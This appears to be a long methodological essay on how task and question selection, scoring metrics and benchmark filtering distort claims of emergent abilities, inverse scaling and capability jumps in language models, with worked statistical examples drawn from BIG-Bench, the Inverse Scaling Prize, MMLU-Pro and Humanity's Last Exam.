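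Three tasks emerged in PaLM's smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters. The models that failed these tasks were from the GPT-3 and LaMDA families, and some were many times larger. These three cases therefore show a difference between model families and provide no evidence about a size threshold.

Wei and colleagues also list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance while GPT-3 at 175 billion and LaMDA at 137 billion did not. The tasks cover anachronisms, words drawn in text characters, combinations of concepts, crossword clues, ambiguous pronouns, films described in emoji, the steps towards a goal, reading comprehension from the GRE exam, linguistics puzzles, logic grids, metaphors (two tasks), finding the odd one out, and questions in Persian. PaLM 62B used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Wei and colleagues suggest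 that better training data and differences in architecture may explain its success, though nobody had tested each difference separately.

These 14 tasks are further evidence that size alone doesn't determine when an ability appears, but they don't show that PaLM 62B was better across the suite. Each task has only one label, so a task that first emerged in GPT-3 or LaMDA isn't on the PaLM list. The lists therefore can't be used to count the tasks on which GPT-3 beat chance and PaLM 62B didn't, which would be the equivalent of the number of reverse prompts.

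### The breakthroughness score

The developers of BIG-Bench proposed a numerical way to find sudden jumps. Zhao and colleagues restate it along with a companion score for steady improvement. Let y₁, y₂ and so on be a task's scores in order of model size. Then

- breakthroughness = I ÷ √(median of the squared steps (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)
- linearity = I ÷ √(mean of the squared steps (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

Here I is the highest score minus the lowest, and is negative if the highest score comes from a smaller model than the lowest does. One large step raises the mean of the squared steps but hardly affects their median. A curve with a single jump therefore gets a high breakthroughness score and a low linearity score.

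| Scores of five models (%) | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 26, 25, 26, 60 | 35 | 2.1 |
| 25, 34, 43, 52, 60 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The formula works as intended on these two curves, but it is very sensitive to how level the flat part is. If the five scores were 25, 25.1, 25, 25.1 and 30%, breakthroughness would be 50, which is higher than for the jump to 60% in the table. If the small models all choose the same option letter every time, their scores are identical, the median step is zero and breakthroughness has no finite value. Ranking tasks by breakthroughness can therefore put trivial improvements at the top.

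A task with few questions can also rank near the top by luck. Suppose a suite has 200 tasks with 32 four-option questions each, and five models of increasing size guess every answer. The largest model will get at least 13 questions right (41%, against an expected 25%) on about 3.8% of the tasks. On about six of the 200, it will be the only model to do so. Someone who allowed for noise in the smaller models' scores could conclude that these six tasks show abilities that appear at the largest size.

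Each further metric or model family gives a task another chance to produce such a pattern. Testing only a few model sizes makes the problem worse, because there may be no larger model to show that the last score was a fluke. The problem nearly disappears for large tasks, because the standard error of a guessing model's score is only about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 questions. But some BIG-Bench tasks are small. A task on logical arguments, one of the 25 that emerged in GPT-3 or LaMDA, has 32 questions, and Wei and colleagues warn that this may add noise.

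*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) applied both scores to Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers started with 74 multiple-choice tasks. They found the two scores were not enough to identify the patterns, so they also inspected the curves by hand and selected 12 linear tasks and 6 breakthrough tasks.

Their choices only partly match those of Wei and colleagues, who had labelled seven of the 12 linear tasks as smooth, three as emergent, one as flat and one as unrelated to scale. Wei and colleagues had labelled three of the six breakthrough tasks as emergent and two as smooth, and had set the sixth aside because it had too few questions. The two studies used different models, so some of these tasks may really scale differently in the two sets of models. Either way, a task's place on one list is weak evidence of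 how it will behave in another model family.

The OPT study also tracked performance on the tasks during training. Even on the six breakthrough tasks, the models improved gradually, though their performance varied a lot between checkpoints. Zhao and colleagues used the two scores to pick the training seeds with the most sudden and the steadiest curves on the same task.

### Jumps that come from the metric

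A jump can also come from the way researchers mark the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this explains most reported cases. They start from the finding that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, which implies that the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly. But many tasks give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has L tokens and each is right independently, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^L.

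| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The first column rises in equal steps, and so does answer quality as measured in the last column. The middle column stays low and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in a real answer aren't independent, but they found that treating them as independent reproduces the shape of published curves. Multiple-choice marking has a similar effect, since the model gets no credit until the right option becomes the most probable one.

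Small test sets and widely spaced model sizes make the curve look even sharper. A model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a test of a hundred problems, so it will seem to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model scored above chance.

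They then analysed BIG-Bench, where at most 5 of the suite's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence by the breakthroughness score. A hand-labelled list of emergent tasks contained 4 such metrics, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the right option is the most probable. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

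The GPT-3 and LaMDA results are stronger evidence than the counts of metrics, because they come from changing the metric while keeping the task and the models the same. The 92% should be compared with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most emergent tasks would too, whatever the cause of the jumps. Many of the other metrics, such as the several scores for gender bias, also look specialised, and if a metric applies to only a few tasks, there are few results in which a jump could appear.

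Schaeffer and colleagues describe an artefact of the metric, which is separate from selection bias. If a researcher decides in advance to test four-digit addition, marks only exact answers as correct and reports every model, the curve may jump because of the metric, without any selection. The jump will recur on new addition problems. Another researcher might score the probability of the right answer but keep only the prompts on which it rises most between two models. That selection will exaggerate the rise even without an all-or-nothing metric, and the rise will shrink on a fresh set of wordings. A study that keeps only the prompts that small models fail and larger ones pass usually has both problems.

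Some jumps persist when researchers change the metric. Wei and colleagues had already used every metric BIG-Bench provides, including several that give partial credit, to score three tasks that require written answers, and performance jumped under every metric. They also found that the loss on six tasks that were emergent in LaMDA improved even among small models whose accuracy was at chance, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But on the three of these tasks that require written answers, the loss also began to improve faster at about the size where accuracy jumped.

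Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models with a continuous score based on the probability of the right option divided by the total probability of all the options. The jump in performance became a smooth rise on a set of Persian questions but remained on MMLU and BIG-Bench arithmetic. When they used the undivided probability instead, arithmetic no longer showed a sharp increase, but MMLU still did.

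In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues conclude from the literature that well-chosen metrics can reduce irregular scaling but not eliminate it.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Wu and Lo proposed a different explanation for the flat part of the curve. They divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. As training compute rose, performance on the hard questions first got worse and later improved. On the easy ones, it improved, got worse and then improved again. Below the emergence threshold, which they identified by looking at the accuracy curve, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. Beyond the threshold, performance improved on both hard and easy questions, and the average rose sharply. They found similar patterns to varying degrees in five BIG-Bench tasks.

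One proposed reason for the early decline on hard questions is that models learn to choose a tempting wrong answer before they learn to avoid it. On a physics question about where heat doesn't flow under the second law of thermodynamics, models below the threshold gave a relatively high probability to an answer that would be right without the "doesn't".

The difficulty measure makes part of this result circular. Wu and Lo define a question's difficulty as its average score across all the models below the threshold, and plot those same models' scores on the easy and hard groups. This would separate the groups even if every question were equally hard. Suppose 30 models guess independently on four-option questions. The lowest-scoring tenth of the questions would average about 11% and the highest-scoring tenth about 39%. If the models guessed again, both groups would average about 25%.

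Some questions in the easiest group don't look easy. One asks roughly what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935, with 90, 70, 50 and 30% as the options. The models below the threshold gave these options average probabilities of 44, 30, 17 and 9%. The first option is correct, so a general preference for early letters or large numbers would be enough to make the question "easy".

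Circular grouping could also change the shape of the curves. Suppose the smallest models have no consistent preferences, but somewhat larger ones share a preference for certain kinds of answer. Questions would go into the easy group if that preference happens to be right and into the hard group if it is wrong. As the preference develops, scores would rise on the easy group and fall on the hard group, even if no model had learned an answer. Scores on the hard group would recover in later models that do learn the answers.

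Wu and Lo applied the same grouping procedure to three tasks without emergence, including the ARC science questions, and most groups improved with scale. The grouping therefore doesn't always produce opposite trends, which is evidence that it doesn't explain everything. This evidence isn't decisive, because shared preferences would distort the groups most on tasks where small models are mostly guessing, and those are the tasks with emergence.

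The scores of the models above the threshold weren't used to group the questions, so they are more informative. Regression to the mean would make these models do better than the smaller models on the hard group and worse on the easy group. They did better on both, so the grouping can't explain the improvement on the easy questions, though it could explain part of the improvement on the hard ones.

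When Wu and Lo measured accuracy instead of the continuous score, the models' results on the hardest questions fell to nearly zero and stayed there. They attribute this to distracting wrong answers. However, choosing the questions those models most often got wrong would also be expected to produce a near-zero score if the models tend to make the same mistakes. A cleaner test would measure difficulty with half of the models and plot the results of the other half, with no model family in both.

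Wu and Lo also used the groups for forecasting. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two. On MMLU, this predicted the rise in accuracy, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to the same models did not. The larger models didn't influence the grouping, so the test is fairer than the plots. But Wu and Lo knew where the jump was when they set the cut-off, and they chose the form of the curves after seeing the pattern. More flexible curves forecast poorly.

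### Selections that hide jumps

Researchers can also make progress look smoother than it is, by leaving out the questions that small models never solve. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a well-known successful forecast that relied on such a choice. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast used the formula

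−(average of log(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, the pass rate is a model's solve rate on a problem, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models.

A problem that a model never solves has a pass rate of zero, and zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore limited the formula to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. The report plots the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

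Because OpenAI recorded its predictions in advance, this is strong evidence that performance on such problems is predictable. The result has little bearing on emergence, because the forecast left out the problems that small models can't solve at all, which are the ones on which an ability could appear suddenly. OpenAI suggests that the same relationship holds for every problem, but the forecast provides no evidence of this for the problems it left out.

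The sorting may have caused the shortfall on the easiest group. Some problems probably ended up in that group because the smaller models happened to do unusually well on them, perhaps due to familiar wording or a similar exercise in their training data. A curve fitted to those results would then overestimate GPT-4's performance. Easy problems may also follow a slightly different curve for other reasons.

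Teams that use small models to choose training data have a practical reason to make a similar selection. If all their models score at chance on a benchmark, they can't use it to decide which data is better, so they may keep only benchmarks that already give a signal. This is sensible for choosing data, but if they later report that performance on the remaining benchmarks improves smoothly with scale, they will have excluded many of the tasks that could have shown otherwise.

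Smooth improvement is less common when researchers look at a broader set of tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study by Gadre and colleagues. They checked whether each task's score was close to a linear function of the model's loss on ordinary text, after a simple transformation of that loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this test. They sorted the other 28 into five groups: some got worse with scale, some rose and fell, some were too noisy, some had no trend, and some showed a breakthrough.

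The 28 irregular tasks are therefore not 28 cases of emergence. Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so their percentage depends on judgement, as the BIG-Bench labels do. The percentage also comes from the models and test settings of a single earlier study.

Those settings matter a great deal. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, and highlighted three on which the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in the first study but improved cleanly in the second. The studies differed in model architecture, prompts and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, scores showed no trend across the second study's models, which had 20 million to 1 billion parameters, but improved across the first study's wider range of models. A team that dropped BoolQ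 because its small models showed no trend would lose a task on which larger models do better.

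## Tasks and problems chosen because larger models do worse

Choosing tasks on which larger models do worse should exaggerate declines in performance, if choosing prompts that larger models pass exaggerates jumps. Some researchers have deliberately searched for such declines, which are known as inverse scaling. Their results are useful for testing selection bias because most abilities improve with model size. If selection accounts for part of a decline, the decline should shrink or even reverse when researchers try other models or prompts.

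### How the Inverse Scaling Prize picked its tasks

The best-known search for such tasks is the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran and described in *Inverse Scaling*. Contestants submitted at least 300 questions with answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of GPT-3 scores by model size. They could run GPT-3 while developing a task, so they could reword or drop questions until scores fell as model size increased.

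The organisers anticipated this and also ran the submissions on models that contestants couldn't access: DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and several unreleased Anthropic models. A task that showed no inverse scaling on these private models was not supposed to win. The judging criteria also included whether the decline would reappear if someone rebuilt the task from its description.

The private models made it harder to tailor a task to GPT-3, but their scores helped decide which tasks won, so they became selecting models too. First-round contestants received their results on the private models and could revise their tasks for the second round.

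The contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. No task met the criteria for the larger prizes. The winning tasks have between 300 and 20,897 questions, so luck on individual answers matters little. Crowd workers agreed with the answer key on at least 98% of the questions they checked, so errors in the key can't explain the declines. Choosing tasks and wordings on which the contest's larger models happened to do badly could still exaggerate the declines.

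### The same tasks on larger models

In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested four of Google's PaLM models, which were not in the contest, on its 11 winning tasks with the original prompts. The largest, with 540 billion parameters, was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for Prompt Injection, where it gives the loss (lower is better).

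| Task | What the model has to do | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Use a symbol's new meaning | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the information that would help answer a question | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalise a sentence without obeying a command in it | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
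| NeQA | Answer questions that contain an added "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous phrase a different ending | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid deduction | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
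| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation without copying the last example's answer | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |

Four tasks stayed inverse, six became U-shaped (performance fell and then rose again), and one improved throughout. Some of these labels are debatable. For example, loss on Prompt Injection improved between the two largest models, but Wei and colleagues call the task inverse. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in a reader's comment under *inverse scaling prize second round winners*, counted nine U-shaped tasks among those scored by accuracy.

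Performance on a U-shaped task may recover only partly. The 540-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1-billion-parameter model on eight of the 11 tasks, including four of the six labelled U-shaped.

The 1-billion-parameter model is an awkward starting point because it trained on 40 billion tokens, while the others trained on 780 billion. On Modus Tollens, Hindsight Neglect and Resisting Correction, PaLM's lowest score is at 8 billion parameters, so the falling part of each curve depends entirely on comparing the 1-billion and 8-billion models.

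The right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so scores of 100% and 0% may show only which word a model tends to output. PaLM's average accuracy over the ten tasks scored this way falls from 52.7% at 1 billion parameters to 36.5% at 8 billion. Without Modus Tollens, it falls from 47.5% to 40.5%.

### A real reversal or an effect of selection

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. In NeQA, for example, the distractor is to answer the question as if the "not" weren't there. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task and get the answer wrong, while the largest models do the real task. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and didn't test it.

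Selection could also explain the improvement. The contest kept tasks on which the models available at the time did badly, so the next model would probably do better through regression to the mean, even if there were nothing special about its size.

PaLM's results at the sizes the contest had already covered help to show whether selection produced the declines. If it had, PaLM should have improved with size from the start, as models do on most tasks. Instead, the 62-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1-billion one on 10 of the 11 tasks. The larger model was trained with nearly as much compute as the largest GPT-3 model, so it was comparable with the models in the contest.

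PaLM got 29% on NeQA, while a model that guesses on its 300 two-option questions should get about 50%, give or take 3 points. This suggests that PaLM was consistently answering the wrong question. The contestants had made the questions by using a simple rule to add "not" to existing ones, which left little room to pick individual questions that models got wrong.

The later rise within PaLM isn't simple regression to the mean either, since nobody chose the tasks for PaLM's low scores at 62 billion parameters. Selection may still have deepened the dip, because the 62-billion-parameter PaLM may share more of GPT-3's errors on these tasks than the 540-billion-parameter one does.

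Researchers could test whether the dip came from quirks of the selected questions or from a distractor task by writing new questions from each task's description, with new wordings, and running all the PaLM models on them. The dip should become shallower if it came from those quirks, but remain if it came from a distractor task. Researchers could also run PaLM on the submissions that didn't win the contest, to measure how much its scores on those tasks rise at 540 billion parameters.

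Changing the prompt had mixed effects. Adding one worked example, drawn at random for each question, made scaling U-shaped or flat on all four tasks where it had been inverse. But with the same example for every question, scaling on Pattern Match Suppression stayed inverse, and the largest model scored 0.2% instead of 24.4%. Telling the model to think step by step, without an example, lowered its accuracy on seven of ten tasks. A new prompt doesn't always help on tasks selected for failure, particularly if the tasks were selected using other models.

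Later models also gave mixed results. According to McKenzie and colleagues, GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Repetitive Algebra but did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that newer reasoning models mostly held steady or improved on the contest's tasks as they reasoned longer. That experiment varied reasoning length instead of model size, so it doesn't show whether the original trends with size would reappear.

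### Single problems on which small models win

Selection can distort results much more when researchers pick individual problems. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Each model gave one greedy answer per problem. Hakim kept the problems on which small models (up to 10 billion parameters) had an average accuracy more than 5 percentage points higher than large models (at least 70 billion).

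This left 115 problems, or 7.7% of the pool: 34 from BoolQ, 29 from CommonsenseQA, 28 from ARC-Easy, 13 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 11 from the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU. On these problems, the small models scored an average of 28.4 points higher than the large ones. Hakim also reports a Cohen's d of 1.34. This measure of effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

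Both figures are circular because they use the same answers that decided which problems to keep. Hakim treats it as notable that all 115 gaps favour the small models, but the rule excluded every problem where the small models didn't do better. The significance tests have the same flaw, because they estimate how often chance would produce such a difference in problems not selected for it.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose every model, whatever its size, has an independent 70% chance of solving each problem. With greedy decoding, the randomness comes from things like how well a problem's wording happens to suit a particular model. With Hakim's group sizes of 10 small and 11 large models, the rule would keep about 45% of the problems. On those problems, the small models would lead by about 18 percentage points, and d would be about 1.6.

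Hakim, however, lists 19 small models and only four large ones, all from the Llama family. With those numbers, the rule would keep about 38% of the problems, with an average gap of about 26 points.

Real problems vary in difficulty, which would lower d, and real models don't fail independently, so the example can't be used to estimate how much of Hakim's gap is due to chance. It does show that equally good models could produce a similar gap and effect size. In the actual pool, the large models did better on 715 problems, about six times as many as the rule kept.

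Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, made a similar selection but treated their tests more cautiously. They compared models that answer questions about images and looked for question categories in which a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family. They kept 375 of 10,434 comparisons, requiring at least 20 questions and a lead of at least five for the smaller model. They call their p-values exploratory because they selected the cases using the same data.

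That caution is justified, because if two equally good models disagree on 30 questions, the smaller one will meet the required lead about 18% of the time. Only about one in ten of the comparisons that barely qualified, with leads of five to seven questions, had a p-value below 0.05, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Saxena and colleagues have better evidence in 13 categories where the pattern appeared in at least three of the four model families.

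Hakim also has some evidence from models that weren't used to select the problems. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was too big for the small group and too small for the large one. It got 40% of the kept problems right, compared with 62–83% for smaller Qwen models. The smaller models' scores were raised because they helped select the problems, but the selection rule didn't directly lower the 32-billion model's score. Some of the disadvantage of larger models may therefore be real.

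Marking errors could still explain why larger models did worse on these problems. Hakim's program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find an answer in a recognised form. In a check of 200 random responses, it read 98.5% correctly. At that rate, it would have misread about 690 of the 46,035 responses. The selection rule would tend to pick the problems where the program misread large models' answers.

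### Why a new prompt narrows the gap

Hakim attributes the large models' mistakes to writing too much. To test this, Hakim ran three small and four larger models on the 115 problems with prompts that asked for brief answers. The mathematics prompt, for instance, set a limit of 50 words. A third set of prompts asked for the answer alone.

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
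| Original | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

The brief prompts raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' by 3.1. Hakim argues that if long answers weren't the reason the large models did worse, both groups should have changed by similar amounts. But choosing problems because the large models did worse on them would, by itself, move the two groups' accuracy in opposite directions.

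Suppose a large model can solve a problem with seven of ten reasonable prompts, and the original prompt is one of the other three. The model fails, which makes the problem more likely to be selected. If we then pick one of the remaining nine prompts at random, the model has a seven in nine chance of passing, whether or not the prompt mentions brevity. Similarly, a small model that passed because the original prompt happened to suit it will tend to do worse with a different prompt.

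Repeating the original prompts as a control doesn't remove this bias, because greedy decoding mostly reproduces the answers used for selection, including those that were right or wrong by luck. The new prompts remove some of that luck. In Li's study of coding benchmarks, selecting in one format and scoring in another cut the measured penalty by about two-thirds. Hakim's brief prompts cut the gap by 67%. The two studies measured different things, so the match is probably a coincidence, but Li's result shows that a change of format alone can have a large effect.

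The unequal changes don't rule out this explanation either. On problems where size helped in the usual way, Hakim reports average accuracies of 78.7% for large models and 68.2% for small ones. Suppose the new prompts moved each group 54% of the way from its original score on the kept problems to its usual score, and also helped every model by 5.6 points. The large models would then gain 26.3 points and the small ones would lose 3.1, the same changes Hakim found. The results therefore don't require an effect specific to large models, although this doesn't prove that the prompts worked this way, since we can always choose two such numbers to fit two results.

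The choice of models makes this worse, because models chosen for doing especially badly on the kept problems have more room to improve by regression to the mean. Hakim acknowledges picking the large models partly because they showed a stronger tendency to overthink, and calls the 67% reduction an upper bound for that reason. Two of the four, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, don't meet the paper's definition of large.

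Running the brief prompts on unselected problems would be a much better test, but the paper has no such control. All 2,415 answers (from seven models on 115 problems with three prompts) are to selected problems. If brevity helped large models only on those problems and had no effect elsewhere, their accuracy on the whole pool would rise by about 2 points. If the gain came from selection, losses on problems the models had previously passed should roughly cancel it. Testing a reworded prompt with no length limit would also help, because brevity couldn't explain any improvement.

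Other studies have tried similar instructions on questions not selected for failure. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) asked five models to be concise on GSM8K, which shortened their answers by about 12% and left accuracy at 99.9% of its usual level. *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025) reports that asking for answers as concise as possible lowered correctness by 1.7 points on average. Neither result suggests that brevity generally improves accuracy. But the five models in the GSM8K test had at most 7 billion parameters, so that test can't show whether brevity helps much larger models.

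### The evidence for overthinking

Overthinking is still a plausible explanation for some of the failures. On the kept problems, large models wrote 59% more than small ones, and the brief prompts cut the large models' median answer from 197 tokens to 78. With those prompts, the large models overtook the small ones on two benchmarks. The small models' 13.1-point lead on GSM8K became a 7.7-point deficit, and their 27.3-point lead on the MMLU subjects became a 15.9-point deficit.

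Hakim takes these reversals as proof that the original prompts had hidden the large models' greater ability. We would expect such reversals if long answers had been the main obstacle, but regression to the mean can also produce them. If the large models are usually better and failed these problems mainly because of an unlucky prompt, a different prompt should put them ahead again.

The reversals are also based on at most 13 GSM8K problems and 11 MMLU problems. If the gap varies between problems with a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error is about 11 points for GSM8K and 12 for MMLU. Leads of 7.7 and 15.9 points are then too small to distinguish reliably from no lead.

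The BoolQ results are harder to explain by overthinking. BoolQ is the only benchmark where answers to the kept problems were significantly longer than answers to the other problems, yet the small models' lead there grew slightly with the brief prompts, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that longer answers help on BoolQ because the model must combine information from different parts of a passage.

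The answer format could explain the difference between benchmarks. BoolQ's original prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No". The original multiple-choice prompts didn't ask for an option letter, but the brief ones did, which could have made correct answers easier for the marking program to find. On ARC-Easy, one of the multiple-choice benchmarks, the gap fell from 71.4 points to 18.8.

This explanation doesn't work as well for GSM8K, where the brief prompt asked for a short solution but didn't specify a new answer format. GSM8K is therefore the best benchmark for testing whether brevity itself helps, and it has thousands of other problems to try the same prompts on.

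## Benchmarks built from questions that models got wrong

Hakim's rule required large models to do badly and small ones to do better. Developers of difficult benchmarks often use one-sided filtering, which applies only half of such a rule. They run current models on a pool of questions, drop the questions the models pass and keep the rest, whether or not any model can answer them. This is useful because a benchmark on which every model scores above 90% hardly shows which model is better. But it also lowers the scores of the models used for filtering, so a later model that wasn't used can seem to show a leap in ability.

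### What a one-sided filter keeps

If the small model does the filtering, the kept set contains the separating prompts and also the prompts that both models fail. The chance of keeping a prompt is 1 − p, where p is the small model's solve rate. The mid-size model's solve rate, q, has no influence. The expected scores on new answers are:

- small model: Σp(1 − p) ÷ Σ(1 − p)
- mid-size model: Σq(1 − p) ÷ Σ(1 − p)

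In the earlier invented pool of 1,000 prompts, both models always solve 300, each model has an even chance of solving each of another 600, and only the mid-size model solves the last 100. The filter keeps about 300 of the 600 even-chance prompts and all of the last 100.

| | Small model | Mid-size model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept prompts, answers used for the filter | 0% | 62.5% | 62.5 points |
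| Kept prompts, new answers | 37.5% | 62.5% | 25 points |
| Whole pool | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

With the two-sided rule, the gap on this pool was 100 points on the first answers and 40 on new ones. A one-sided filter biases the gap less because it distorts only one of the two scores. The small model's zero is partly due to bad luck, but the mid-size model's 62.5% is an unbiased score on a hard set of prompts.

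One-sided filters also collect faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question stays in. A two-sided filter would usually reject the question, because it also requires some model to match the key. Suppose 2% of a pool has wrong keys, no model matches them, and a one-sided filter removes 80% of the pool. Wrong keys then make up 10% of what remains, and a perfect model would score 90%.

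### How three well-known benchmarks used earlier results

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks from BIG-Bench. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), its developers dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. They also dropped tasks that had fewer than 103 examples, had more than three subtasks, lacked human scores or used an unsuitable metric.

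This filter selects whole tasks, so luck on single questions matters less. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* lists 250 questions for the Boolean expressions task and 187 for the causal judgement task, which gives a standard error of three or four percentage points. The filter keeps tasks on which the best model scored below the raters, so luck could still decide whether a task is included when the two scores were close.

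*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* mentions that GPT-3, PaLM and other models couldn't beat the average rater on these tasks when asked directly. For any model whose results helped to choose the tasks, this follows from how they were chosen. A later model that beats the average rater on a few of them has done something new, but it may be only slightly better than the earlier models.

To build *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version of MMLU, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave the MMLU questions to eight models with 6 to 13 billion parameters: four Llama-2 models from Meta, two Yi models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models got right, about 42% of MMLU. They then added questions from other sources and increased the number of options from four to as many as ten. Reviewers later found 350 wrong answers in the answer key for the remaining MMLU questions.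 Dropping questions that models get right raises the share of such errors.

GPT-4o scored highest in the first results, with 72.6%. Two of the filter models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, scored 33.7% and 30.9%. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by only one point on MMLU but by nine on MMLU-Pro. The filter can explain little of the increase. If both models would have passed all of the dropped questions, removing them would widen a one-point lead to 1.7 points. The rest must come from the extra options, the new questions and other changes to the test.

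Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used the strictest filter of the three for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 experts in over a hundred subjects. Before submitting a question, each contributor had to try it on several leading models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. Every model had to get a written-answer question wrong, but one model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, in case it had guessed.

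If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to change details of the question, such as the number of options. The filter therefore selected for wordings that happened to make these particular models fail, as well as for difficult content.

### The rise on Humanity's Last Exam

In early 2025, o1 had the best score on the full benchmark, 8.0%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and GPT-4o 2.7%. All four models had been used to filter the questions. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

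The 66-point rise reflects both real progress and the effect of the filter, which set the starting level. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the scores above zero to noise and warn against reading small changes near zero as progress.

The test conditions also changed, as Fable 5.2 used tools, whereas the early models wrote out their reasoning and then an answer. Phan and colleagues also removed questions with serious errors after the first release, so the two scores may come from slightly different sets of questions.

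Chance failures by the filter models can't explain much of the rise. Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking weren't used in the filter, and they scored 3.0% and 6.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini did best among the early models outside the filter, with 13.4% on the questions without images. These questions were too hard for the models of the time, and Fable 5.2 answers most of them correctly.

The rise doesn't measure how much better models have become at expert questions in general. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. As a rough illustration, if every attempt were a separate question, the filter models between them would have passed about 81% of the pool. A later model that passed all of those and 74% of the rest would score 95%, 14 points more than the filter models together.

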